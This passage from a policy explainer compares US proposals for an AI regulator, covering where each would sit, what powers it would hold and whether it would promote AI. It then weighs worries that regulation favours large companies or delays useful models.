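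ControlAI acknowledges that moving the regulator out of the Commerce Department has drawbacks as well as benefits. It accepts that Congress might keep the regulator there or choose the energy or homeland security department. But it advises against the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, because legal restrictions would make it difficult for them to deal with American companies.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a cabinet department instead. They would pause advanced AI development until the department had written its rules, and ban superintelligence permanently. Developers would have to submit plans before building a model and get final approval before releasing it publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists monitoring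 models and supervising the removal of dangerous abilities among the department's tasks, but not promotion.

*Slaughter* hardly affects this plan, because presidents could already dismiss cabinet secretaries. The plan provides full structural separation but almost no independence from the president. Just before the sponsors unveiled their bill in September 2026, Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins. A secretary serving a president with that view would be under pressure to approve models quickly. A department devoted to one industry might also become that industry's advocate in cabinet, even without a legal mandate to promote it.

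| Proposal | Where the overseer would be | Power over AI companies | Promotional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | NIST, in Commerce | None | Supporting American leadership |
| S. 3952 | NIST, in Commerce | None | Finding ways to promote AI development |
| ARI | Commerce, or several agencies | Binding standards, penalties and emergency orders | None proposed |
| Federation of American Scientists | Federal clearinghouse | Assigns auditors to companies that opt in | None in its main recommendations |
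| ControlAI | Outside Commerce, by preference | Licences and shutdown orders | None proposed |
| Sanders and Casar | New cabinet department | Approval before release, and bans | None in the sponsors' summary |

The two bills that keep promotional duties would give the centre no power over companies, so those duties would matter more if Congress later made the centre a regulator.

### Would a new regulator protect large companies or slow useful AI?

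Critics of new regulators argue that rules favour the companies that can most easily afford them. If testing and paperwork cost every covered developer $10 million a year, that would add 10% to the costs of a company that spends $100 million on training, but only 0.1% for one that spends $10 billion. In its markup of OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology similarly compares audits and compulsory evaluations to a "tollbooth" that start-ups reach just as they catch up with the leaders. It also warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is open to influence from whichever company has the most technical skill.

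Supporters of regulation can reply that a high threshold exempts nearly everyone, and that fees can rise with a company's spending. According to the markup, American law already has a partial remedy for undue influence, since agencies must consult the public and give reasons when they change binding rules.

These replies work better for ARI's rules, which would cover only a handful of developers, than for ControlAI's plan. ControlAI would require a licence for any data centre capable of more than 10¹⁷ calculations a second, roughly what 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do. Many universities and small cloud companies have that much computing power, so the objection about large companies is much stronger against ControlAI's plan.

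Critics also worry about delay. Suppose a regulator can review 10 models a year and companies finish 15. If every model needs approval, as Sanders and Casar propose, five must wait, perhaps including one that would help hospitals find flaws in their software. If developers may release a model once a deadline passes, as OpenAI proposes, up to five reach the public without a full review. The choice between these rules may matter as much as which department the regulator belongs to. A bigger staff would reduce the problem under either rule.

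Some people who want stronger oversight think Sanders and Casar's bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". The bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which the best current models arguably do. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but a court might read the definition more broadly than its sponsors intend.

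The strongest reply to the worry about delay is that American developers already face delays. ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models using criteria it hasn't specified. Companies therefore can't prepare for the review or tell whether their rivals are treated the same way. A regulator that published its standards and let developers appeal its decisions in court might well approve their models sooner.
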